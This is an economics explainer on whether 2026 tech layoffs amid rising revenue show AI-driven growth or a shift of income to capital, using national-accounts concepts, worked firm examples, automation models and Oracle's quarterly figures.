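# Whether rising revenue alongside layoffs shows AI-driven growth or a shift of income to capital

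## What revenue, output, profit and growth each measure

In 2026 technology companies cut jobs on a large scale, most often citing artificial intelligence as the reason, while many of them reported record results. PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that American technology companies cut close to 140,000 jobs between January and late July, more than a third of all layoffs announced in the country in that time. In a separate count, the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026) put the worldwide total for the first half of the year at over 120,000 and noted that many of the companies were earning record profits as they cut. Oracle, the database and cloud company, shrank its workforce by 13 percent while spending 55.7 billion dollars on data centers, and cited AI adoption as a cause in its filing with US securities regulators (Stan, *Oracle cuts 21,000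 jobs, SEC filing blames AI*, 2026).

Commentators read rising revenue alongside layoffs in two ways. The growth reading is that AI lets the economy produce more than it otherwise could, so companies need fewer people for each unit they sell. The shift reading is that money that used to go to workers as pay now goes to owners as profit. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, said in May 2026 that AI was showing signs of making workers more productive and might also be directing the returns to investors and business owners.

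Growth and a shift of income to capital can happen together, because growth concerns how much the economy produces and the shift concerns who gets it. Take an economy that produces 100 and pays its workers 60. If output rises to 110 at unchanged prices and pay rises to 66, there is growth but no shift. If output stays at 100 and pay falls to 57, there is a shift but no growth. If output rises to 110 and pay rises to 62.7, there are both, because workers receive more in total but their share has fallen from 60 to 57 percent. Crediting AI with any of this also requires knowing what the same economy would have produced and paid without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

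The headlines are about revenue and headcount. Drawing conclusions about production or shares of income from those two figures takes several steps, and most of the confusion in the debate comes from skipping them.

### From revenue to GDP

Revenue is the money a company receives from sales, or price times quantity. It rises 10 percent whether the company sells 10 percent more at the same price or charges 10 percent more for the same amount. Statisticians remove the effect of price changes by dividing sales by a price index, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note* on labor productivity describes. The result, called real output, measures the quantity produced.

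Revenue also includes money that a company passes on to its suppliers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, gives the example of a kayak maker that buys fiberglass, rubber, aluminum and energy. The money from kayak sales is the firm's gross output, which for most industries is the same as revenue. The materials and energy it buys are intermediate inputs, and gross output minus intermediate inputs is value added. Adding up every company's revenue would count the fiberglass twice, once when its producer sells it and again in the price of the kayak. Adding up value added avoids this, and the total across all industries is gross domestic product (GDP). Economic growth usually means a rise in real GDP, so a company contributes to growth through its real value added, and its revenue can be a poor guide to that contribution.

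BEA's inputs also include services that a firm buys from other industries or from abroad, so a contractor's fee counts as an input, just as the aluminum does.

Value added is also income, since somebody receives all of it. BEA divides it into employees' compensation, taxes on production and imports (less subsidies), and gross operating surplus. The explanatory note *Gross Product Originating* describes a second national total, gross domestic income, as the sum of the costs and incomes that arise in producing GDP. In principle the two totals are equal, though statisticians build them from different data. Gross operating surplus includes most capital income, which goes to owners and lenders as profit, interest and rent. It also includes the earnings of the self-employed, some of which are pay for work. Profit is narrower than capital income because a company reports it after paying its lenders.

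Profit can also be measured before or after depreciation, and for AI the difference is large. A company that buys servers records the purchase as capital expenditure, not as an intermediate input, and deducts the cost from profit over later years as depreciation. A company that rents the same computing from a cloud provider records the bill as an intermediate input immediately. If the computing costs 10 a year either way, the renter's value added and profit before depreciation are both 10 lower than the owner's, although both firms do the same work on the same machines and have the same profit after depreciation.

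### The labor share

The labor share is workers' compensation (wages and benefits) divided by value added in the same period, both in current dollars. It depends on whose value added is counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the share at 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, while Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) measured pay against all gross domestic income. The nonfarm business figure excludes government and nonprofits, whose output statisticians estimate largely from staff pay, and adds an estimate for the labor of the self-employed.

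A short piece of algebra connects this share to productivity. Write W for hourly compensation, H for hours worked, P for the price of output and Y for real output. Then

labor share = (W × H) / (P × Y) = (W / P) ÷ (Y / H)

W / P is real hourly pay, measured in terms of what the workers produce. Y / H is real output per hour, which is labor productivity. For small changes, dividing one by the other amounts to subtracting their growth rates:

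growth of the labor share = growth of real hourly pay − growth of output per hour

Labor's share of income falls when productivity grows faster than real hourly pay. This is true by definition, whether the cause is technology or something else. If productivity and real hourly pay both rise 3 percent, the share stays the same. If real pay rises only 1 percent, the share falls by about 2 percent, even though workers are better paid than before. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the same relation using money wages: when the share falls, productivity, prices or both have been growing faster than wages.

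According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly compensation in nonfarm business rose 4.5 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the price of output rose 4.1 percent and output per hour rose 2.1 percent. Adjusted for the price of output, hourly compensation therefore rose 0.4 percent. Because this was less than the 2.1 percent growth in output per hour, the labor share fell by about 1.7 percent of its earlier level, or a little under one percentage point.

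The formula works only if pay and output are adjusted with the same price index. The bureau's "real hourly compensation" series rose by 1.0 percent over that year, not 0.4, because the bureau adjusts it for consumer prices, which rose more slowly than the prices of what businesses produced. Consumer prices are the right index for measuring what workers can buy with their pay, but using the 1.0 percent figure in the formula makes the labor share appear to fall by 1.1 percent, which is too little.

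Adjusting productivity and pay with different price indexes can exaggerate a shift of income as well as hide one. Giandrea and Sprague (2017), in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share*, split the gap between productivity growth and growth in real hourly pay into the fall in the labor share and the difference between the two price indexes. In the fifteen years after 2000, productivity grew 1.1 percentage points faster than real pay. The falling labor share accounted for 0.6 points of that gap. The other 0.5, nearly half, came from the difference between the price indexes, not from income moving to owners.

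The labor share has other limits. Giandrea and Sprague point out that it counts a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wage together, so a company that replaced ten support staff with two AI engineers at the same total cost would show no change. It also assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, in work that Giandrea and Sprague review, attributed about a third of the measured decline to that assumption. Finally, the usual series uses gross value added, which is measured before depreciation. Giandrea and Sprague consider the gross version better for judging whether pay keeps up with productivity, and a net version, after depreciation, better for judging how much of the output available for consumption workers get. If firms move toward equipment that wears out or goes out of date quickly, the gross labor share can fall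 while owners have no more to spend than before.

### One headline, four different firms

A hypothetical firm has 100 staff, revenue of 100, no debts and no taxes. It buys inputs for 30, which leaves value added of 70. Of that, 45 goes to staff and 25 is profit before depreciation. A year later, it has 90 staff and revenue of 110, and management credits AI. The remaining staff earn the same as before, so the pay bill has fallen to 40.5.

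At least four things could have happened. The firm may have produced 10 percent more and sold it at the old prices, or produced the same amount and charged 10 percent more. It may have sold 10 percent more by taking every extra sale from a rival. Or it may have sold 10 percent more while moving the ten jobs to a contractor, who charges 4.5 for the work.

| | Revenue | Purchased inputs | Value added | Pay | Profit before depreciation | Labor share | Firm's real output | Revenue per employee |
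|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 30 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 64.3% | | 1.00 |
| (a) More output, old prices | 110 | 33 | 77 | 40.5 | 36.5 | 52.6% | +10% | 1.22 |
| (b) Same output, higher prices | 110 | 30 | 80 | 40.5 | 39.5 | 50.6% | no change | 1.22 |
| (c) Sales taken from a rival | 110 | 33 | 77 | 40.5 | 36.5 | 52.6% | +10% | 1.22 |
| (d) More output, jobs moved to a contractor | 110 | 37.5 | 72.5 | 40.5 | 32 | 55.9% | +10% | 1.22 |

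In case (a), where the firm actually produces more, profit rises by 11.5, of which 7 comes from new value added and 4.5 from lower payroll. Both readings of the headline are right about this firm, because it produces more and a larger share of what it produces goes to the owners. The identity also holds, but changes this large require division instead of subtraction. Pay per worker is unchanged and output per worker is 1.222 times what it was, so labor's share of value added falls from 64.3% to 52.6% (64.3 divided by 1.222).

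Firm (b), which raised its prices but not its output, is the most profitable of the firms. Its profit rises by 14.5, of which 10 comes from customers paying more for what they already bought and 4.5 from no longer paying the staff who left. Output per worker has still risen by 11 percent, a real gain, because ninety people now do the work of a hundred. Revenue per employee overstates this gain, rising by twice as much. Value added per employee is also misleading unless it is adjusted for price changes. Without that adjustment, it is 0.89 here and 0.86 for the firm that expanded, which makes the firm with no growth in output look more productive.

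When the extra sales come from a rival (c), the winner's accounts are identical to those of the expanding firm, so an analyst can't tell the two cases apart from those accounts alone. The rival's revenue falls by 10, its inputs by 3 and its value added by 7. If it keeps its staff on the same pay, its profit also falls by 7. Across the two companies, value added is unchanged, pay is 4.5 lower and profit is 4.5 higher. For the country, that is a shift of income without growth, at least until the ten people who lost their jobs start producing something in new ones.

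If the contractor in case (d) has no other costs and passes the whole 4.5 on to the ten workers, nobody's pay has changed and a hundred people are still doing the work. Together, the firm and contractor have value added of 77, pay of 45 and profit of 32. The labor share is therefore 58.4 percent, compared with 55.9 percent from the firm's figures alone. Output per worker, counting all hundred, is up by 10 percent. The rise in profit of 7 comes entirely from the extra output, not from the layoffs.

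The headline does not prove a shift of income inside the firm. The labor share falls in every row because the example holds pay per head at 0.45. If the expanding firm had raised pay per head to 0.55, its pay bill would have been 49.5 and its labor share would have stayed at 64.3 percent, with the same revenue and the same ninety staff. Many technology companies do not report total pay separately, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the labor share fell.

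### The trouble with revenue per employee

The basic objection to revenue per employee is that it rises from 1.00 to 1.22 in all four cases. People use it because most listed companies publish both revenue and headcount. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses it as a "tractable proxy", on the grounds that total factor productivity (real output relative to labor and capital together) needs much richer data and stronger assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025), a study of more than 3,000 listed Chinese firms, uses it to measure labor productivity and estimates total factor productivity separately.

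That Chinese study divides the year's revenue by the number of employees at the end of the year. This common convention is usually harmless, but it overstates revenue per employee when there are layoffs during the year. If the firm in the example dismisses its ten people in the last week of December, a hundred people earned the 110, so revenue per employee was 1.10. Dividing by the year-end headcount of ninety gives 1.22.

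Contractors distort the measure, as the example shows. They can also affect official productivity figures, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists purchased services, including contract employment, among the many influences on measured output per hour. It adds that the figures do not isolate labor's contribution to growth, because new equipment and better organization also raise output per hour.

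An acquisition can raise revenue per employee without changing how anyone works. Suppose the original firm, with 100 staff and revenue of 100, buys a distributor whose 10 staff resell 36 worth of goods for 40. Revenue per employee rises from 1.00 to 1.27, but value added per employee falls from 0.70 to 0.67. A company that shifts from consulting, where nearly all the cost is people, toward reselling hardware sees the same effect. National statisticians avoid this problem by counting only the margin of retailers and wholesalers, which is their sales less the cost of the goods, as BEA explains. Investors who divide a company's reported sales by its headcount usually make no such correction. Exchange rates can also raise reported revenue. An American company with half its sales in euros reports 5 percent more revenue when the euro gains 10 percent against the dollar, even if it sells no more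 than before.

Researchers with access to company records can use a better measure. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) uses confidential records at Statistics Canada to subtract intermediate expenses from each company's revenue, deflates the result by an industry price index, and divides it by average employment over the year. Subtracting intermediate expenses at least partly corrects for the contractor's invoice, because the bill no longer counts toward the firm's output, but the contractor's workers are still missing from the headcount. The subtraction also corrects for the distributor, and averaging employment over the year corrects for the December layoffs.

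It deals less well with prices. An industry index removes only the industry's average price change, so when a firm raises its prices by more than its competitors do, the difference is counted as output. *Detecting Learning by Exporting and from Exporters* (2023) shows formally that productivity estimates based on deflated revenue contain a term for the gap between the firm's own price and the common index, so they mix demand conditions with efficiency in production. In the example, if only this firm raised its prices and the index did not move, its deflated value added would rise 14 percent, from 70 to 80, even though it made exactly what it made the year before. If the whole industry raised prices by 10 percent, the index would bring the figure down to 72.7, much closer to the correct 70. Sometimes a higher price reflects a better product and should count as more output. For software that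 changes every few weeks, it is hard to say how much of a price rise reflects improvement and how much reflects market power.

Even a perfect version of this measure would not show which sales a firm took from a rival, because the winning firm really has produced more per worker. To identify those sales, a researcher needs figures for the firms that lost them.

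## When automation adds to output and when it only moves income

A layoff lowers a company's costs but does not by itself raise revenue, because what customers pay doesn't depend on how many people made the product. When revenue rises after a layoff, the company has sold more or charged more. The layoff could have helped only indirectly, most obviously by letting the company cut its prices to sell more.

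The firm in the earlier example has 100 staff, spends 30 on inputs and 45 on pay, and makes a profit of 25. Suppose it sells 100 units at 1.00 each, and AI software then lets 75 people make the same 100 units. Total pay falls by 11.25 and the software costs 1.25 per 100 units, so the firm saves 10 and the cost of making each unit falls from 0.75 to 0.65.

If the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 10 percent, to 0.90. The increase in sales depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in quantity for each 1 percent fall in price. With an elasticity of 2, the firm sells 20 percent more and revenue rises to 108. With an elasticity of 0.5, it sells 5 percent more and revenue falls to 94.5. A firm with enough market power can instead leave the price at 1.00 and keep the saving.

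| | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Staff | Profit | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 64.3% |
| Price cut, elasticity 2 | 0.90 | 120 | 108 | 90 | 30 | 57.4% |
| Price cut, elasticity 0.5 | 0.90 | 105 | 94.5 | 79 | 26.25 | 57.4% |
| Price unchanged, saving kept | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 35 | 49.1% |

With elastic demand, the firm's revenue rises 8 percent while its staff shrinks 10 percent, which is the pattern in the headlines. Revenue understates the growth, since output rises 20 percent. With inelastic demand, revenue falls even though the firm makes more than before with a fifth fewer people. To keep all 100 staff at the lower price, the firm would have to sell 133 units, which requires a demand elasticity of about 3.3.

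The firm earns most by keeping its price the same, even when demand is elastic. It then keeps the saving, and its revenue does not change. It will cut the price if rivals with the same software undercut it. Whether customers get the saving therefore depends largely on competition. If they do, the elasticity of demand determines how much more they buy.

Elasticity also depends on how many firms cut prices. A firm that cuts prices alone faces very elastic demand because it wins customers from its rivals. When every firm in the industry buys the same software and lowers its prices, total sales grow only as far as customers want more of the product.

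In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) tested how elasticity affects jobs in a simulated labor market of 300 people and 25 firms, where AI workers apply for jobs at 70 percent of the human wage. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 4.1 points at 2, and by 0.3 points at 8, the last too small to distinguish from zero. At an elasticity of 2, layoffs accounted for only 7.2 of the 12.2 lost jobs. The other 5.0 were openings that AI filled, which a count of layoffs would miss.

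Making AI more expensive made unemployment worse in this simulation. When AI cost as much as a person, unemployment rose by 9.2 points even though firms dismissed no one, because firms had less reason to expand and still filled many openings with AI. That result depends heavily on the assumption that AI applicants never have to search for vacancies. Wages also stay fixed, and Fofanah calls the parameters stylized. The more important limitation here is that each firm's demand curve doesn't shift when other firms expand, so no firm grows by taking a rival's customers.

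### Tasks that move from people to machines

The example so far takes the 25 saved jobs as given. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains where such savings come from, and much of the later economics of AI builds on its model. The model starts from the observation that making anything takes many tasks. A shirt needs design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and transport, and either people or capital (machines and software) can do each one.

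Now arrange the tasks in order of how much better people are at them than machines. Somewhere along the line is a boundary. Capital does the tasks below it and people do those above. Automation moves the boundary up, so that capital takes over tasks people used to do. The effect on workers follows from an identity:

total pay = value added × labor share

When firms automate more tasks, the labor share falls because people do a smaller part of the work. This is the displacement effect. Value added rises because firms now do some tasks at lower cost, and this raises demand for people in the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect. In this model, automation always lowers the labor share of the industry that automates, but total pay can rise or fall.

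In the simplest version of the model, each task takes a fixed share of spending, so the labor share equals the share of tasks that people do. If people do 60 of 100 tasks and machines take over five of those, the labor share drops from 60 to 55 percent. Value added then has to grow by about 9 percent (60 divided by 55) for total pay to stay the same. If it grows by 12 percent, total pay rises even though the labor share has fallen. If it grows by only 2 percent, total pay falls by 6.5 percent.

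If automation were the only force, the labor share would keep falling. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute its long stability to technology also creating new tasks that people do better than machines, such as programming and database design in the computer era. This "reinstatement effect," as they call it, raises both the labor share and value added. In earlier work they found that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

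*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which the labor share settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear and about 60 percent if new tasks fully offset automation. New tasks in the model are exactly as productive as the ones machines took over, so output is the same in both cases apart from a small effect through saving. New tasks therefore change who receives about a fifth of national income, with little effect on growth.

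The effects combined when American farming mechanized in the nineteenth century. As horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread, the labor share in agriculture fell from 33 percent to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870. But demand for labor grew in the economy as a whole. Activity moved from farms to industry, where labor's share was higher, and new factory and clerical jobs raised industry's labor share from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890.

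Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate displacement and reinstatement separately. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced US labor demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent, so the two almost canceled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent. Productivity growth also slowed, and growth in total pay per capita fell from 2.5 to 1.33 percent a year.

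These estimates infer task changes indirectly. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the change in each industry's labor share, subtract what the prices of labor and capital can explain, and attribute the rest to tasks moving between labor and capital. That last step requires competitive markets. If a firm raises its margin, or if sales move to "superstar" firms that pay out little of their revenue in wages, the labor share falls and the method counts the fall as displacement. In the price example, both firms automated the same work, but the firm that kept its saving has a labor share of 49.1 percent, against 57.4 percent for the one that passed it on through a lower price. The method would therefore find more automation at the firm that kept its saving.

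### How much a cost saving adds

The productivity effect has a simple approximate size. According to a rule named after the economist Charles Hulten,

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of costs that the automated tasks make up × fraction by which their cost falls

Suppose an economy has total costs of 100, and workers earn 5 of that for tasks that AI can now do. If AI does them for 3.50, a saving of 30 percent, the economy gains 1.50, or 1.5 percent. The other 3.50 of the workers' former pay goes to whoever supplies the AI, some of it as wages for the people who build and run it. If AI does the tasks for 4.85, a saving of 3 percent, the same workers lose their jobs, but 4.85 goes to the supplier and the economy gains only 0.15 percent.

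Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation technologies that save little "so-so" and argue that they threaten employment more than brilliant ones do. In 2019 they gave the example of automated customer service, which replaced people but, in their view, did not do the job very well. A firm will adopt such a system as long as it saves something. When management attributes a layoff to AI, an outsider can infer at most that management expected a saving, not whether it expected to save 3 percent or 30.

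Both savings fall well short of the 9 percent growth needed to keep total pay unchanged in the 60-task example. But the rule measures the gain from the same labor and equipment, before any new investment. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models a growing amount of AI capital. Output per worker rises in every case, while wages depend on how closely AI substitutes for people. The wage falls if AI can replace workers at a constant rate in everything they do, and rises if AI is a less perfect substitute, as in the paper's main calibration. Even when the wage rises, income still shifts toward capital.

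Automation also saves more where workers are scarce and well paid, because the labor it frees is worth more. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this is why automation seems to have gone better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is aging quickly, than for workers in the United States.

But some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, for example because of a union contract or because the employer shares its profits. Economists call this extra pay a rent. In later work that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas review in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation disproportionately targets tasks with high rents, so it takes away workers' extra pay without adding much output.

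Suppose a job pays 100 to someone who could earn 80 elsewhere. If software does the job for 90, the firm gains 10 and the worker loses 20. The economy is 10 poorer, even if the worker starts the other job immediately, because it has spent 90 on software to free labor worth 80. If the software costs 70, the firm gains 30, the worker still loses 20, and the economy gains 10. Hulten's rule, applied to the firm's own costs, would count the firm's whole gain of 10 or 30 as growth, because it assumes that wages equal what the labor is worth elsewhere.

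### Estimates for the whole economy

Acemoglu applied the rule to the entire US economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which circulated in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2025. He took about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by pay, as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find AI worth using in 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He took an average labor cost saving of 27 percent from two experiments with early chatbots and writing assistants. Labor is a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.7 percent over the decade.

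Acemoglu then lowered the figure, arguing that the experiments covered tasks that are unusually easy for AI to learn. In June 2026, he still put the ten-year gain at roughly 0.55 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

The calculation is best read as an estimate based on what was known about AI in 2023 and early 2024. The result is very sensitive to the inputs because they are multiplied together. If firms found AI worth using in all the exposed tasks instead of 23 percent of them, the formula would give 3 percent, or 6 percent if the labor saving also doubled.

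Later researchers have mostly kept the formula and changed the inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that about 42 percent of current jobs are potentially exposed, meaning that generative AI could automate at least half of their activities. This figure is a share of jobs, so it can't be compared directly with Acemoglu's 20 percent, which is a share of tasks weighted by pay. The paper also bases its adoption estimates on how the commercial web and cloud computing spread. A table of forecasts by the investment firm Apollo, in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), lists the paper's result as 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055.

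Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, estimate much larger gains. Using projections for 65 US industries, they find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, or about 9 percent over a decade. The abstract of a longer paper by the same economists, which the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) quotes in *奇跡か伝説か*, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.9 points a year. The three economists follow Acemoglu's method in the first step but use their own figures for exposure and adoption.

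The second step of Filippucci and colleagues' calculation accounts for elasticity. When some industries become much more productive and their prices fall, customers may spend the savings on things that AI has not made cheaper, such as haircuts or building work. Industries with slow productivity growth then make up more of the economy and hold back overall growth, which economists call the Baumol effect. Filippucci and colleagues find that this effect stays small if customers readily buy more of what has become cheaper, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

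Adoption has grown quickly since Acemoglu's estimate. St. Louis Fed economist Alex Bick and others, cited in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, estimate that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI on the job in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. This figure cannot simply replace Acemoglu's 23 percent, which is a share of exposed tasks, because it includes workers who use a chatbot only occasionally.

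The largest disagreement is over the saving per task. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and attributes the entire gap between their estimates to this difference. Acemoglu's figure of 27 percent came from people who used an early assistant and still did the work themselves, so it is weak evidence about systems that carry out a whole task with occasional supervision. Separate evidence covers how much time people save in practice and whether that saving raises output.

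The split between workers and owners also depends on which input changes. If an estimate rises because AI can do more kinds of work, more jobs are at risk, but if it rises because AI does the same work more cheaply, the economy gets more output for each job lost. Two forecasters who both expect 3 percent can therefore disagree completely about what happens to workers.

### When every firm automates at once

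Everything so far assumes that someone buys the output. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask what happens if the people who lose their jobs are also the customers. They conclude that competing firms will automate more than is good for them. If they are right, layoffs could bring neither growth nor a gain for owners.

Their model has N identical firms, each with L tasks. A person does a task for a wage w and AI does it for a lower cost c, so each automated task saves s = w − c. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate, a. Tasks get progressively harder to hand over, and a number k sets how quickly that cost grows. Workers spend part of their income on the sector's product. When someone loses a job, part of the lost income comes back through a new job or government support, and the sector loses the spending that the rest would have paid for. Call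 that lost spending d per automated task. A firm's profit is then

profit = starting profit + L × (s × a − d × average a − ½ × k × a²)

The first term in the brackets is the firm's saving on pay, which depends on its own choice. The middle term is the lost spending, which depends on the average choice across all firms because customers who have lost their jobs buy less from every firm. The last term is the cost of integrating AI.

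The trap comes from that average, because a firm that automates one more task keeps the whole saving s but loses only d/N in sales, while its rivals lose the rest. It automates until the integration cost of the next task equals the difference, at a = (s − d/N)/k. If all the firms could decide together, they would count the full loss and stop at a = (s − d)/k. A firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so even a firm that foresees the whole outcome has no reason to hold back. The gap between the two levels grows with the number of firms, because each bears a smaller share of the lost sales, and it disappears for a monopolist, which bears the full loss.

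In their illustrative case, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half of their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of the income they lose. With a wage of 1, the saving s is 0.70 and the lost spending d is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With very many firms, each firm's share of that loss is close to zero, so each automates 0.70/k of its tasks. The joint optimum is half that, 0.35/k.

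When k is 1, the firms automate 70 percent of their tasks, although 35 percent would be best for them, and workers' total income falls by 49 percent instead of 24.5 percent. At 70 percent, the profit formula gives a gain of zero, so each firm earns the same as if none had automated, despite having cut most of its staff.

The factor of two depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half their income in one sector. Few industries sell that much to the people they employ. If workers spent 5 percent there instead, d would be 0.035 and firms would automate 70 percent of tasks when the optimum is 66.5 percent, an error of about a twentieth. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas respond to the general objection by arguing that a single sector understates the problem, since laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. That is fair, but an analysis of the whole economy also has to track where profits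 and payments for AI go. The basic model assumes that neither returns to the sector as demand.

The paper relaxes several of these assumptions. If owners spend some of their profits in the sector, the gap narrows but does not close. In the illustrative case with seven firms, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks. The paper's formula gives 61 percent if owners spend half of their profits in the sector, which is still far above 35 percent. When there are very many firms, owners' spending makes almost no difference, because each firm still ignores nearly all of the loss it causes.

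Profits can return as demand through investment as well as through owners' consumption. When owners spend their profits on data centers, builders and electricians earn part of that money.

Falling wages do not close the gap either. As people lose jobs and wages drop, replacing the remaining workers saves less, so firms automate less, but the problem disappears only when wages have fallen almost to the cost of AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reasonably do not consider this a solution.

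Fixed output is the assumption that matters most for the question of growth. In the basic model, an automated task produces exactly what a person produced, so automation cannot add to output. When spending falls, the price falls until everything sells. Some of what workers and owners lose in the model is therefore a gain to other buyers, who get the same goods for less money, but the model's measure of welfare leaves those buyers out.

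Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more per task than a person does. They find that this widens the gap, because each firm hopes to take sales from its rivals, but these gains cancel out across firms. However, total spending in their model depends only on incomes, so cheaper products can never bring more money into the sector. In the terms of the price example, demand has an elasticity of exactly one. They note that lower prices let each dollar buy more, and that the result does not mean better AI makes people worse off overall.

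Critics also dispute the paper's claim that a universal basic income would not slow the race and that only a tax on each automated task would. Forward Future, a newsletter, objects that this finding follows from the paper's definition of basic income as a flat sum that cannot affect a firm's decision. It adds that, in the paper's own model, the trap shrinks as displaced workers recover more of their income, whatever the source. The paper does warn that its result does not cover every kind of basic income.

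A broader objection, not aimed at this paper, is that people who fear mass displacement assume the amount of work is fixed. Fortune (2026) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a version of this argument: when one thing gets cheaper, people find new things to want, and supplying them creates jobs. The model allows for this possibility. If displaced workers ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that unlikely, because studies of past layoffs find large and lasting losses of earnings. But those studies follow the people who lost their jobs, and spending depends on everyone's pay, including that of people who take newly created jobs.

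*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) keeps the link between layoffs and demand but treats human teams as a fixed overhead and has firms pay for AI by usage. If the effect on demand is strong enough, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so the same region could end up with many jobs or few. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's result still holds when the effect is weak. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, local shareholders ease the problem by spending their profits, but in *The Reverse Big Push* local ownership can make the bad outcome possible in more situations, because the usage fees leave the region whoever owns the shares.

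Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and say that displacement has not yet reached the scale where this would show. Record profits at companies that are cutting staff do not fit that pattern, but they do not rule out the trap, because in the model profits can rise and still be lower than they could have been. If displaced workers recovered 60 percent of their lost income instead of 30, with k still at 1 and very many firms, automation would raise each firm's profit by 0.105 per task. The gain would have been 0.125 if every firm had stopped at 50 percent of its tasks instead of 70, but the firms' accounts would show only that profits had gone up.

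## What the accounts of large technology companies show

A company that cuts staff and earns a higher profit may owe the increase to lower payroll costs, higher sales, or costs paid in cash but not yet deducted. Published accounts make it possible to roughly separate these causes. Oracle is a useful test because it cut 13 percent of its staff in a year when it also spent heavily on data centers. Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, is a useful contrast because it has no data center business to complicate its figures. It cut nearly half its staff in February 2026 and credited AI.

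Oracle (2026) reports revenue of 19.3 billion dollars and net income of 4.76 billion for the three months to 31 August. The table compares that quarter with the same quarter of 2025. The headcounts are for the end of May in each year, just before the quarter began.

| Oracle, billions of dollars | Quarter to August 2025 | Quarter to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 14.93 | 19.35 | +30% |
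| of which cloud infrastructure | 3.35 | 7.39 | +121% |
| of which cloud applications | 3.84 | 4.22 | +10% |
| of which software licenses and support | 5.72 | 5.55 | −3% |
| of which hardware and services | 2.02 | 2.19 | +8% |
| Staff | 162,000 | 141,000 | −13% |
| Cost of running cloud and software | 3.61 | 6.40 | +77% |
| Services, sales, research and administration costs | 6.03 | 5.64 | −6% |
| Operating income | 4.28 | 6.73 | +57% |
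| Interest expense | 0.92 | 1.43 | +55% |
| Net income | 2.93 | 4.76 | +63% |
| Depreciation | 1.35 | 3.16 | +134% |
| Capital expenditure | 8.50 | 28.50 | +235% |

Both headcounts come from Oracle's annual filing, according to a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail (2026). The fall of 21,000 is net of hiring, so more than 21,000 people must have left. Oracle was still recruiting for AI and data center jobs during a further round of cuts in September (Hale, 2026, *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring, but hiring continues*).

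### The growth and the layoffs were mostly in different businesses

Cloud infrastructure accounted for $4.0 billion of Oracle's $4.4 billion revenue increase. This business rents out computing power, much of it for training and running AI models. Revenue from everything else Oracle sells grew by 3.3 percent.

Oracle (2026) reports that its revenue rose by 10.0 billion dollars in the year to May, with cloud infrastructure accounting for 7.9 billion of the increase. Revenue from its other businesses grew by 4.4 percent, partly because the dollar weakened. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, for example, revenue rose 9 percent as reported but only 3 percent at constant exchange rates.

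Oracle does not publish a price for its computing, so outsiders cannot divide its cloud revenue exactly into price and quantity. But during the August quarter it added 850 megawatts of data center capacity, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter, and since the end of May it had delivered more than 300,000 AI chips to customers. Additions on that scale suggest that most of the revenue growth came from greater real output rather than higher prices.

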